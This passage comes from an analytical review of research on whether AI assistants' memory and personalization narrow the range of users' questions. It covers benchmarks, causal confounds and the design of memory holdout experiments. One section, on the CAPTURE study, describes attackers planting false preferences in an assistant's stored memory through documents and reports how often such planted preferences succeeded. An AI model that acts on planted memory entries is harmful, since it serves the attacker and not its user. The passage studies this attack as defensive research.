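| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 66.4% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 85.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 46.4% | 40.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7% | 61.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

On these figures, personalization removed about half of the useful options that the models would otherwise have given. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is doubtful. With the profile and three retrieved conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5% in a separate check on the number of retrieved conversations, but 30.6% in the main results for what appears to be the same condition. The study's own regression also gives much smaller estimates.

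Wang and colleagues also divided the number of options in each personalized answer by the number in an answer without personalization. For two requests they examined more closely, 33 of 40 personalized answers had fewer options than the unpersonalized answer, and a teenage musician got only 13% as many. But this ratio is noisy. In the published examples for one request, answers written without a user profile had from 12 to 19 options, a difference that user information could not have caused.

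The researchers tried to prevent the loss by having models first consider whether they needed the profile and the retrieved conversations. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personal remarks from some models, such as telling a retired police officer that GDP is like a crime statistic. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding such remarks rose from 15.6% to 91.0%, but its recall of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. An answer can therefore omit much of what the user could have used even if it never mentions the profile.

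#### Who loses which options

The attribute exclusion rate compares how often models leave out a useful option for people with and without some characteristic:

AER = exclusion rate with the characteristic − exclusion rate without it

An exclusion occurs when an answer leaves out an option that would be useful to the user. For a question about extra income, answers steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. Answers were less likely to mention consulting to users in poor physical health. The judge's instructions give consulting as an example of a reasonable option for someone who is ill, so by PRISK's own standard, omitting it was an exclusion rather than sensible tailoring.

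These patterns come from one question with 42 options, tested separately for several characteristics. About two options per characteristic would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, and the researchers do not report a correction for this.

The formula is also flawed because it averages over everyone in a group, including people to whom the option is useless. Suppose an option is useful to 90% of young users and 30% of older ones, and a model leaves it out half the time for everybody. The exclusion rates are 45% and 15%, so the difference is 0.30 even though the model treats both groups alike. Averaging only over people who would find the option useful gives 50% for each group and a difference of zero.

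Wang and colleagues say that a larger difference means the characteristic caused the exclusion. Showing this would require changing only that characteristic in the profile. In ordinary profiles, a young user is also more likely to be a student with little money, and any of these facts could explain why the model mentions surveys.

### Who decides what is useful

In PRISK, GPT-5.1 judged usefulness after reading a short description of each user. Six human annotators checked a sample of 34 of its decisions and agreed with 84% of them on average, with individual annotators ranging from 71% to 97%. The annotators were not the users themselves, and they assessed decisions the model had already made, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch.

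A judge that marks too many options as useful can also defeat the purpose of the measure. For one request with 13 possible options, the judge marked all 13 as useful to each of the five users in the published examples. Recall then equals coverage, and every shorter answer counts as a loss. The list also contains only options that some model suggested, so no answer loses a point for omitting a good idea that every model missed.

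Annotators' average rating of usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.6 for answers without personalization to 4.3 for answers with both the profile and the retrieved conversations, although recall halved. Perhaps the missing options were of little use, since few people need 15 ways to earn extra money. People may also not notice that options are missing if they never saw them. Ratings of the answer alone can't show which explanation is right.

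Real users could help to settle this. After a user has read a personalized answer, a researcher could show her an unlabeled mix of options the answer omitted, options it included, and irrelevant ones. She would mark those she would have wanted to consider before deciding. The user still makes the judgment, as deference requires, but she makes it after seeing the alternatives. Personalization may already have shaped her taste, so a second round after a period with the assistant's memory turned off would be more convincing.

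### When users want a preference to count

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents RPEval, a benchmark that pairs a stored preference with an everyday question. Depending on the question, the answer should ignore the preference, use it as support alongside general suggestions, or be based mainly on it.

| Correct use | Example | Human accuracy | Accuracy of four models |
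|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Likes blue, asks for a reading list | 86% | 6–38% |
| Support | Likes spicy food, asks for a restaurant | 100% | 34–84% |
| Dominate | Is vegetarian, asks what to order | 98% | 24–96% |

The benchmark defines a filter bubble error as letting a preference dominate when the user would also want general suggestions, or would not want the preference used at all. In one case, a parent who favours high-protein food asked for fresh vegetable dishes for a child who had started to like vegetables. GPT-4.1 applied the parent's preference to the child's meals, suggesting chicken rolls, a beef salad and other dishes with added protein.

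Models were bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. When a question came with several preferences, humans classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for models. In free-form answers, models often used irrelevant preferences and rarely neglected relevant ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four models tested, had the lowest score. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so current assistants may do better.

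The human scores probably overstate somewhat how well people do. GPT-4.1 helped generate the labels, and annotators who disagreed with a label read the model's reasons for it. The researchers kept the case only if the annotators agreed that they had been wrong, which removed cases on which reasonable people differ. "Ignore" is the correct label for 61% of the full dataset, but that share reflects how the researchers built the dataset, not how often real users want an assistant to disregard the information it has.

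The wording of a request can reveal whether a stored preference applies to it. Feng and colleagues built a method that predicts how a user would phrase the request if the preference applied, then compares this with the actual request. For example, a parent who wanted high-protein dishes for a child would probably have mentioned protein, so leaving it out suggests that the preference doesn't apply. On failed cases from a commercial assistant, the method handled 83% of preferences correctly, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt. Reminding the model to consider whether preferences applied reduced the figure to 24%.

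RPEval and PRISK can score the same answer differently. If the convert wants his diet to dominate every answer about food, RPEval would mark one-sided answers as correct because it judges them by what the user intends. PRISK would count the useful options those answers omit, whether or not he wants to hear about them. A study of harm needs both results. When an answer matches the user's wishes but omits useful options, the study should also show him what is missing and ask again what he wants.

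## Why a history alone cannot show who caused the narrowing

Suppose a user's conversations covered eight effective topics a year ago and cover five now. If her range would have fallen to six without the assistant's influence, two of the three lost topics are user-driven narrowing and one is system-driven. If it would have fallen to four, the assistant slowed the narrowing, so its contribution is negative. Her history shows the drop from eight to five, but not how far her range would have fallen without the assistant's influence, because it records only what happened with that influence present.

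The third number also depends on which alternative the actual assistant is compared with. To find the effect of memory, the analyst has to estimate what the user would have asked the same assistant with memory switched off. To find the effect of the assistant as a whole, the analyst has to estimate what the user would have looked into with a search engine, a library or nothing at all. The two comparisons can give different results, so researchers should state which one they used.

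### What leads to the next question

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. For a user whose assistant has memory, the main arrows are these:

- Events in her life influence her interests.
- Her interests influence her questions.
- Her questions influence the stored profile, because memory extracts facts from them.
- The profile and the current model influence the answers.
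- The answers influence her later interests and questions.

An assistant's memory can narrow a user's topics only if her stored profile affects the answers and the answers affect her next question. But her past interests also link the profile to the next question, because they shaped the profile and usually persist. Statisticians call this kind of link a back-door path. Because of it, a profile full of wildlife photography predicts another question about wildlife photography even if she never reads the answers.

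Probe questions test only whether the profile influences the answers, since no user reads those answers and then asks something else.

The usual way to close a back-door path is to compare cases in which the common cause is the same. *Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) does this for recommender systems, which choose items such as films or products for each user. It estimates how a user would respond if shown a particular item, adjusting for the user's identity and past interactions. In its causal graph, adjusting for these two variables closes every back-door path between the item and the response.

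Two things make this harder with an assistant. First, the profile may draw on sources outside the chat history, such as email. An email confirming an exam date could change both the profile and the user's next questions, and an analyst with only the chats would not see it. Second, memory builds most of the profile from the history itself. If the software always turned the same history into the same profile, users with the same history would never have different profiles, and adjusting for history would leave nothing to compare. Chance differences in what memory extracts provide some variation, but outsiders can rarely observe it.

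*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes between predicting how a user's preferences will develop and estimating what they would have been if the system had followed a different policy from the first interaction. A method that can do the first cannot readily do the second, because the analyst has to infer what the user was like at the start and then estimate how the other policy would have changed her. That requires a model of how people change, and a mistake in the model would carry over into the estimate of who caused the narrowing.

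### Two processes with the same log

A small example shows how complete the ambiguity can be. A deck holds one card for each of four topics: photography, travel, cooking and tax. A random draw decides the topic of each conversation, and the card then goes back into the deck with a duplicate. After n conversations, of which nₖ were about topic k, the chance that the next one is about topic k is

(1 + nₖ) / (4 + n)

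All four topics start out equally likely, but a topic that happens to come up often early on tends to stay common. If seven of the first ten conversations were about photography, the next has an 8 in 14 (57%) chance of being about photography too. In the long run, entropy averages about 1.56 bits, which corresponds to roughly three effective topics instead of four.

Now suppose the deck represents the user's own interests. Each conversation about a subject makes her more interested in it, and the assistant has no effect on what she asks next, so she causes all of the narrowing.

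Alternatively, the deck represents the assistant's memory. The user likes the four topics equally and always will, but she takes up whatever topic the assistant suggests. The assistant picks its suggestion at random from memory, and every conversation adds an entry, so the assistant causes all of the narrowing.

Every possible sequence of topics is exactly as likely with the changing user as with the steering assistant, so no measure computed from the topics can distinguish the two cases, even with a million histories. The order of events doesn't help either, because in both cases the profile fills with photography before the next question about photography.

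A log that includes the assistant's answers still doesn't settle whether the assistant caused the narrowing. An assistant has to make suggestions to steer a user, but one with no influence could make them too. If it predicted the user well, it would suggest photography when she was going to ask about it anyway. The share of suggestions that users follow therefore doesn't measure steering.

Erasing the memory would distinguish the two cases. The changing user would continue with photography, while the user with the steering assistant would return to four equally likely topics. Real histories also contain clues that the card example leaves out. If someone writes that her daughter was born on Tuesday, a run of questions about sleep has an obvious explanation. Such clues make one cause more plausible, but they don't show how much of the narrowing that cause explains.

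### Confounds within one history

Many ordinary events change a history without any steering by the assistant. The table lists several that affect a single user's record.

| Cause | What happens | How it misleads | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life events and seasons | A deadline, an exam or a baby crowds out other subjects | The onset looks like system-driven narrowing; the recovery can hide steering | Compare the same months in different years; ask the user what happened |
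| Fading novelty | A new user tries many things and keeps the few that work | The early months look like narrowing | Leave out the first months, which also discards any early steering |
| A second assistant | The user moves her programming to another product | Looks like narrowing although her interests are the same | Collect her history from every assistant she uses |
| Shared account | A partner starts or stops using it | An arrival looks like broadening, a departure like narrowing | Ask who uses the account |
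| Automated use | A script sends the same prompt hundreds of times | Looks like narrowing | Remove near-identical prompts |
| Model and interface updates | A new feature brings in new tasks, or a new layout favours old ones | Can go either way; an analyst may attribute the effect to memory | Compare users who received the update at different dates |

When an update to the assistant causes narrowing, the system is still the cause, so updates are a confound only for someone who wants to isolate the effect of memory. The WildChat regressions could not compare users who switched versions on different dates, because everyone switched at once.

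Message volume is another confound, since growing use looks like broadening unless the samples from each time window are the same size. Volume can even reverse a result, as Yao (2026) found with a different kind of record in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The data did not show who used AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI help would probably produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. After ChatGPT's release, quick retries fell by 1.9 percentage points among people who had joined since the launch of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, relative to users who had joined by 2018, when Yao adjusted for how many solutions each person submitted. Without that adjustment, the same comparison shows a rise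 of 1.8 points.

### Changes in who is being measured

Averages over many users can also mislead, because the average can change even when no individual's behaviour does. Yao tested for this with 1,712 people who were active on Codeforces both before and after ChatGPT's release. Practice on the site as a whole had moved towards habits that suggest AI help, but these established users did not move in that direction when ChatGPT appeared, and any movement was in the opposite direction.

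Yao concludes that the shift came mainly from new cohorts who arrived with different habits. This is convincing for the established users, but it isn't the whole explanation. In a regression that compares each person with their own past, the newcomers' first-attempt success also rose by 5.9 percentage points relative to that of the earliest users. People who joined shortly before the AI tools appeared looked the same, at the same stage of their careers, as people who joined afterward, so part of the shift may be beginners maturing, with or without AI. An analyst studying assistants should therefore compare cohorts at the same stage of use, in addition to fitting a separate trend for each user.

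Dropout can also create the appearance of narrowing. For example, 50 users might have ten effective topics each and another 50 might have four, for an average of seven. If 30 of the broad users try the assistant on everything, find it disappointing and leave, the average among the remaining users falls to 5.7, although nobody has narrowed. Restricting the analysis to people who stayed throughout removes this false trend, but the result then applies only to such people, as with the donated ChatGPT histories.

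In Yao's study, the minimum-activity rule removed 43.3% of the programmers linked to two elite contests that ban AI, compared with 33.5% of the others. AI-like habits had no significant relationship with skill gains in the contest group under this rule, but had a significantly negative one under a looser rule. Yao therefore calculated how far the dropouts could have distorted the difference between the groups. The headline estimate was 9.8 rating points per unit of the habit score, with a range of 0.35 to 11.95. A study of narrowing could report a similar range instead of a single figure.

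Even if nobody joins or leaves, an average can hide opposite changes among users. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) studied 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes on the social network. It counted an interaction as exploratory if the user did not follow the post's author and no account the user followed had already shared it. Over users' first eight weeks, the exploratory share of interactions fell from 24.3% to 21.0%. The table shows the three groups behind this modest decline.

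| Path over eight weeks | Share of users | Exploratory share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 34.6% | 38.1% to 20.7% |
| Rising | 35.0% | 16.3% to 25.0% |
| Rising, then falling | 30.4% | Peak of 26.7% in week 2, then down to 16.9% |

The average does not describe the third of users whose exploration grew. Some of the difference between them and the users whose exploration fell may be chance, because clustering users by the shape of their curves will find rising and falling groups even in random fluctuations, and because the group that fell had started unusually high.

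The Bluesky result also provides a baseline, since it suggests that attention can become less exploratory on a platform that does little to steer it. The default feed shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, so an algorithm that learns people's tastes is unlikely to have caused most of the decline. Users can choose other feeds, but Failla and colleagues cite evidence that few did.

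Comparisons between people with memory on and people with memory off are subject to self-selection, because users choose the setting themselves. Someone who starts writing a novel has a good reason to switch memory on the same week, and she would have asked about fewer other topics anyway. Cases like hers make memory look more harmful than it is. The bias would run the other way if the people who switched memory on were mostly enthusiasts who keep finding new uses for the assistant. Where memory is on by default, the unusual group is the people who turned it off, perhaps because they ask about private matters.

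An analyst can check whether the two groups already had different trends before anyone changed the setting. That would catch some of the bias, but it would miss cases like the novelist's, because she turned on memory when she started her project. Random assignment solves this problem because users' plans then don't affect who gets memory.

### What recommender researchers tried

Recommender systems posed the same problem years before assistants had memory. They adapt to what people choose, and people choose from what they offer.

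Tien Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied MovieLens, a website that recommends films. They dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because the site had picked those films to learn the user's tastes. They also dropped the next three months, partly because newcomers were still rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten, which gave every period the same sample size. Some users took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, while others never took any.

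MovieLens's recommendations became more alike over time, and so did the films that people rated. Nguyen, Hui and their colleagues call the narrowing of the recommendations slight in their conference paper. People who took recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them. A user of an adaptive system can therefore narrow even if the system slows the narrowing. But the study does not prove that MovieLens slowed it, because people chose whether to take recommendations. Those who did may have been more curious to begin with, and might have narrowed less on any website.

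Researchers could easily copy this design with an assistant by comparing people who follow its suggestions with people who ignore them. The comparison would have the same self-selection problem. It would also have a new one, because an assistant's suggestions often continue the current subject, so people who stay on one subject would be more likely to count as followers.

#### Separating the stages

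Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. As they explain in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), they measured how much news from the opposing political side friends shared, how much of it appeared in the ranked feed, and how much people clicked on. They concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than the ranking did. According to the journal's summary, ranking reduced exposure to opposing news by roughly 15%, and people clicked on 70% less of the opposing content. These are round figures from a summary, so the order of the two effects deserves more weight than their sizes.

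Facebook's ranking responds to earlier clicks, so some of what the study counts as ranking may reflect users' earlier choices. An item's place in the feed also affects whether anyone clicks on it, so some of what the study counts as choice may reflect the ranking.

The stages need changes before they apply to conversation. Facebook had a fixed stock of articles that friends had shared, whereas an assistant composes its answers. The analyst has to create a substitute for the stock by asking the same question without the user's profile and listing the options that appear. The next stages are the options given with the profile and the options the user takes up. Conversation also has an earlier stage that a news feed lacks, in which the user writes the question. If she asks only for arguments against a congestion charge, most of the filtering has happened before the assistant answers.

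#### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came closest to rerunning a person's history. They point out that logs show what people watched but not what the platform would otherwise have led them to, while automated accounts show what it recommends but not what a real user would have watched anyway. Their design combines the two:

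1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched.
2. Have four automated accounts watch the first 60, so that YouTube receives the same evidence about each of them.
3. Let one account continue with the 60 videos that the person watched next.
4. Let the other three follow recommendations by a fixed rule: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.
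5. Subtract the average partisanship of what a rule-following account watched from that of the person's own path. The study calls the difference the user's preference.

The researchers did this for 125 people from a large American panel. Of these, 32 had centrist viewing histories and 93 watched far-right channels to varying degrees. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, its recommendations have, if anything, moderated what people watch.

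The result is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations move such viewers further to the right within 60 videos. It is weaker evidence about what people would have watched without a recommender. The people chose all 120 videos on a site that was recommending things to them, so their "preference" may include tastes that earlier recommendations had formed. The study also measured partisanship rather than variety, and an account could move towards the political centre while watching an increasingly narrow range of videos.

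The first half of this design works well with an assistant. A researcher could feed the same saved conversations to several accounts and let each build a profile. The second half is harder because someone has to write the next message. A bot on YouTube can follow recommendations by clicking, but a bot in a chat can only accept suggestions, and many answers contain none. The user's real later messages are an imperfect substitute because she wrote them in response to the answers she actually received. "Try the second one" makes no sense after a different list. Replaying her messages can show how a profile changes the next answer, but not how that answer would have changed her next question.

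A second YouTube experiment applies more easily to AI assistants. It switched accounts with a far-right viewing history to moderate videos and measured how long the old history affected recommendations. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They stayed on the homepage longer, particularly after the 120-video history.

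A researcher could build a profile with an assistant from a year of questions about one subject, switch the account to other subjects, and ask the same probe questions after every ten conversations. The number of conversations before the answers match those of an account without the old subject would show how long that subject continues to affect the answers. This would measure how much the assistant hinders a user who wants to move on from the subject, but it would not show who caused the original narrowing.

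### A change of mind or a corrupted memory

Memory software faces a related problem whenever a new statement contradicts an old one. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of a user whose profile records that she likes detailed technical explanations. In week six, a request for short summaries without code appears. She may have become a manager, want brevity only in certain meetings, or be joking after a long answer. The request may also come from a document in which an attacker planted it. All four possibilities would look the same within a single turn.

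Simple rules judge such a sentence by how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference and by where the new statement came from. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these two features:

false acceptances + false rejections ≥ 1 − δ

The errors are the share of planted statements that the rule accepts and the share of genuine statements that it rejects. δ is the total variation distance between genuine and planted statements on the two features when the attacker imitates genuine statements as closely as possible. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0 and the rule does no better than chance.

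Against one attacker, the researchers estimated the distance at 0.34, which puts the minimum sum of the two error rates at 0.66. A rule that trusted only what arrived through the user's own messages accepted 21% of planted statements and rejected 46% of genuine ones, for a sum of 0.67. A classifier that could read the whole history reduced the sum to about 0.33.

The same mathematics applies to the deck of cards example, where the changing user and the steering assistant produce topic logs at a distance of 0. Any rule that uses the topics to tell the two apart therefore has error rates that add up to at least 1. Reading the whole history helped in Hossain and colleagues' test because genuine and planted statements left different traces there, but user-driven and system-driven narrowing may not.

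The CAPTURE system reads the history, keeps long-term values separate from passing goals, and asks the user when it is too uncertain. In simulated conversations, it acted on 83.5% of genuine changes. A memory system that favoured recent statements acted on slightly more, 85.7%, but planted preferences affected its answers in 51.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for CAPTURE. An attacker who adapted to CAPTURE raised CAPTURE's figure to 24.7%.

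Asking the user gets around the limit because her reply is new information, but asking would be much less useful for deciding who caused a narrowing. CAPTURE separates what the user wants from what someone else wrote into her profile, and it treats any preference she confirms as genuine, even if the assistant's answers produced it.

The study's method of collecting real histories is more relevant. Forty people each completed four to six sessions over two to three weeks with the same neutral assistant, a small open model with no memory between sessions. The researchers chose it so that none of the memory systems they wanted to compare could have shaped the histories. After each session, participants judged whether each preference the software had extracted was genuine, temporary, specific to one context or incorrect. The researchers then froze the histories and replayed them to every memory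 system.

Histories of this kind could show how much people narrow when no stored profile affects the answers they get. Even without memory, the assistant's ordinary answers and suggestions could steer people, and everyone would be exposed to the same model's tendencies. Two or three weeks is also too short to observe a sustained fall in anyone's range of topics. A longer study would need people willing to do without memory for months, and they might not be typical users. Replaying the histories through each memory system would show how that system interprets them, but not what participants would have asked next if it had been answering.

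## Field experiments on memory features

In a memory holdout, the company behind an assistant turns memory off for a randomly chosen group of users, sessions or queries and leaves it on for the rest. Life events, fading novelty and users' own plans affect both groups about equally because the assignment is random. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, memory is the likely cause.

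None of the experiments described below both withheld memory from a random group of users and measured narrowing. They randomized something other than memory, measured a different outcome, or did not randomize at all. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. In February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with "a small portion" of free and Plus users, according to its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). If OpenAI chose these users at random, those without memory were a holdout group, but the announcement does not explain how it chose them.

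### What to randomize

| Unit | Example | What the comparison measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved item | Leave one fact out of one answer | The effect of that fact on that answer | Anything that builds up over time |
| Session | Switch memory off for one conversation | The effect of the profile on that conversation | Changes in the user that outlast it |
| User | Switch memory off for six months | The total effect, including changes in the user's interests | Which fact or answer was responsible |

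*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) shows why randomly deleting a memory from storage often fails to measure its effect. A memory can affect an answer only if the software retrieves it, so deleting one that would not have been retrieved changes nothing. The memory then appears to have no effect, even if it would have changed the answer had the model received it. In the paper's tests, random changes to storage left the retrieved text the same 52.2% of the time.

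Their method instead randomizes retrieval by reserving a few places in the prompt for memories drawn at random with known probabilities. With 90 questions, two reserved places per question and a pool of 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times on average. The researchers compare answers with and without each memory, giving more weight to appearances that were less likely. On benchmark questions, this improved how well the estimates separated the memories needed for an answer from the others, from 0.54 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

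Behnam and Wang used benchmarks and an existing memory system, not live users, and measured how well the model did its task. With live users, the same random draw could decide whether a note about a user's interest in wildlife photography enters the prompt when she asks for a Singapore itinerary. That would show how much the note changes the itinerary and whether her next message is about camera lenses.

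*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) randomly assigned one of seven kinds of memory to each session with an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini. Forty people completed 1,872 sessions over four months. The simplest kind of memory was a summary of earlier conversations. The other six added material to this summary. Three added the most important 10%, the most important 50%, or all of the user's earlier messages, and the other three added passages retrieved from those same sets of messages.

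More memory raised the companion's accuracy on factual questions about earlier conversations from 19.7% to 70.1%. But users' satisfaction hardly changed. Average ratings for each of the six larger memories were within 0.06 standard deviations of those for the summary alone. Every session included a summary, so the experiment can't show what would happen with no memory.

The ratings may have stayed flat partly because the extra memory rarely affected what the companion wrote. Sumida and colleagues found 72 moments when a user mentioned something from an earlier session or tested the companion's memory. With the whole history in its prompt, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about these moments correctly, but its ordinary replies included only 7.9% of the same facts. A holdout therefore needs a check that memory changes the answers, for instance with probe questions. Otherwise, a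 finding of no narrowing could mean that the assistant did not use the profile.

The researchers have released the conversations, so anyone could test whether sessions with more memory covered fewer subjects, but this would measure only the immediate effect. Suppose memory leads a user a little further towards photography each week. By summer she asks about photography even in sessions without the extra memory, because her interests have changed, and the summary includes photography too. Both kinds of session are equally narrow, so comparing them shows almost no difference, even though her range of topics may have halved.

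Detecting that kind of feedback loop requires keeping some users without memory long enough for their interests and profiles to diverge from those of users with memory. Random assignment is as important as duration, as *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. For four weeks, 60 adults discussed their stress with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. For half of them, it also remembered sleep, heart rate and activity data from a smart ring.

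The chatbot with ring data recommended body-related coping skills more often than the one without (14.5% of suggestions against 5.7%), and its users used slightly more body-related words (1.76% against 1.45%). This would fit the start of a feedback loop in which memory changes the answers and the answers change the user's language. But people joined a group by responding to one of two flyers, one of which offered a smart ring, and those attracted by the ring might have talked more about their bodies anyway. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% with ring data and 3.6% without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

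### Running a holdout for months

A holdout works best with new accounts, because existing users have already read personalized answers that may have changed their interests. Their old conversations also remain available, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if a user turns memory off and later back on. Someone who spent three months without memory and the next three with it would therefore have a profile covering both periods, which rules out the simple design in which each user tries both conditions in turn.

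Switching memory off for a random half of the memory group after six months would still be useful. If memory had narrowed these users' topics, researchers could see over the following months whether the dropped topics came back.

#### Opt-outs

Some users in the memory group will turn memory off. Suppose 20% do, nobody in the holdout can turn it on, and average entropy falls by 0.08 bits more in the memory group than in the holdout. This 0.08-bit difference is the intention-to-treat effect, because it compares the groups as assigned, including users who opted out. It estimates the effect of offering memory.

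Dividing it by 0.8 gives 0.10 bits, the average effect on compliers, who use memory if the company offers it and not otherwise. Comparing only those who kept memory on with the whole holdout would bring back self-selection. The division also assumes that being in the holdout affects users only by depriving them of memory. A user who responds by writing a substitute profile of herself, a page long, in the custom instructions breaks this assumption.

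#### Dropout

Memory may also keep people using the assistant. If 90% of the memory group and 80% of the holdout are still active after six months, the active memory group includes people who would have left without memory, and their topics may be broader or narrower than other users'.

If memory never drives anyone away, these extra people make up 11% of the remaining memory group. The analyst can estimate the effect twice, once without the 11% of that group whose entropy rose most and once without the 11% whose entropy fell most, and report both results. If changes in entropy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, each removal moves the estimate by about 0.13 bits, in opposite directions. A ten-point gap in dropout could therefore hide a real effect of 0.1 bits or produce a false one. To avoid this, researchers could pay people in both groups to complete a few later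 surveys about their interests, even if they have stopped using the assistant.

#### Message volume

Memory could also lead people to use the assistant more, which would raise measured entropy. For a user with 40 equally common topics, an increase from 60 to 75 conversations in a window raises the uncorrected estimate by about 0.1 bits. Randomization doesn't remove this error, because memory itself causes the difference in the number of conversations.

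Drawing the same number of conversations from each user's window largely solves the problem, but it excludes users who have too few. If the analysis requires 50 conversations and memory increases use, more light users will qualify in the memory group than in the holdout. The required number should therefore be low enough for nearly everyone to qualify. Controlling for message volume in a regression has a similar flaw, since it compares users whom memory made more active with users who were active without it.

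### How many users a holdout needs

With two groups of equal size, the number of users needed in each is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual changes in entropy, and δ is the difference between the groups that the experiment should detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning that four in five such experiments would detect a true difference of size δ, z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 0.6 bits and δ is 0.1 bits, or about 7% of a user's effective topics, the formula gives

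n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.1² ≈ 565

Detecting a difference of 0.05 bits would require about 2,260 users per group, while detecting 0.2 bits would require 141. The 0.6 is a planning assumption, so researchers should first estimate it from existing histories, using the same windows and corrections.

Opt-outs and dropout increase the number of users needed. If 20% of the memory group turn memory off, an effect of 0.10 bits on the users who keep it on becomes a difference of 0.08 bits between the groups, and detecting that requires about 880 users in each group. If 30% of users also drop out, each group has to start with about 1,260. That is a large study for outside researchers, since the donated ChatGPT histories came from only 300 people, but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

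Duration matters even more if the effect accumulates. Suppose memory lowers entropy by 0.02 bits a month. After 18 days the difference would be only 0.012 bits, and detecting it would take about 39,000 users per group. After six months it would be 0.12 bits, and about 390 users per group would be enough.

### An experiment on the assistant's persona

The closest published experiment measured entropy but changed the assistant's manner instead of its memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, studied 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based assistant, for 18 days in December 2025. The company randomly gave about half of them a warm, empathetic persona and the rest a concise, neutral one. Both groups used the same model, with the same capabilities.

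The researchers sorted messages into three intents: carrying out a task, socializing, and exploring knowledge. They divided the entropy of each user's intents by its maximum possible value, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. With the warm persona, people sent 24.2% more messages and their intent entropy was 5.8% higher.

Message volume may explain some of this increase. The main analysis uses uncorrected entropy, and the effect is 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale in an alternative model. Users averaged about 9.6 rounds (a user message and the response to it) with the neutral persona and 11.9 with the warm one. For a user who pursues all three intents equally, the extra rounds would raise uncorrected entropy by about 0.02. The average error is probably smaller, because it is zero for the many users who had only one intent, but it could still be a large part of the effect.

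Results from the first session suggest that the increase in rounds doesn't fully explain the change in entropy. Rounds rose by 16.0% among users who began by socializing and by 15.9% among those who began with a question about knowledge, but entropy rose by 9.2% in the first group and did not change significantly in the second. The same change in the assistant may therefore broaden one kind of use and not another, which is a reason to analyze user groups separately in a memory holdout.

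Intent entropy was 4.6% higher with the warm persona in the first six days, 56.3% higher in the next six and 51.9% higher in the last six. But Li and colleagues included every user in all three periods, even those who had stopped using the assistant, and more people came back with the warm persona. Much of the larger difference in the later periods could come from having fewer inactive users, whose entropy was presumably counted as zero, rather than from broader interests among active users.

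Labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the difference between personas. Human annotators checked the opening intents of 1,600 first sessions and found an error rate of 16.3% with the warm persona and 16.0% with the neutral one. A memory holdout should include the same check, because personalized answers might change how users phrase their messages, which could affect how software labels them.

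### Staggered rollouts

If a company won't run a holdout, researchers may be able to use a staggered rollout, in which a feature reaches some groups or regions before others. Suppose average entropy falls from 2.4 to 2.2 bits in a region that gets memory and from 2.3 to 2.2 in one that doesn't have it yet. The difference-in-differences estimate is the first change minus the second, or −0.1 bits. The regions can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without memory both would have changed by the same amount.

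An event-study plot can partly test the assumption of parallel trends. It shows the estimated difference between the regions in each week or month, relative to the difference in the last period before the launch. Differences close to zero before the launch make the assumption more plausible. After the launch, a one-off effect would appear as a step, while a feedback loop would appear as a gap that keeps widening.

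#### Change.org's AI writing tool

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 1.5 million petitions. Change.org released an AI tool for drafting petitions to everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia. Trends in the four countries were parallel before the tool appeared.

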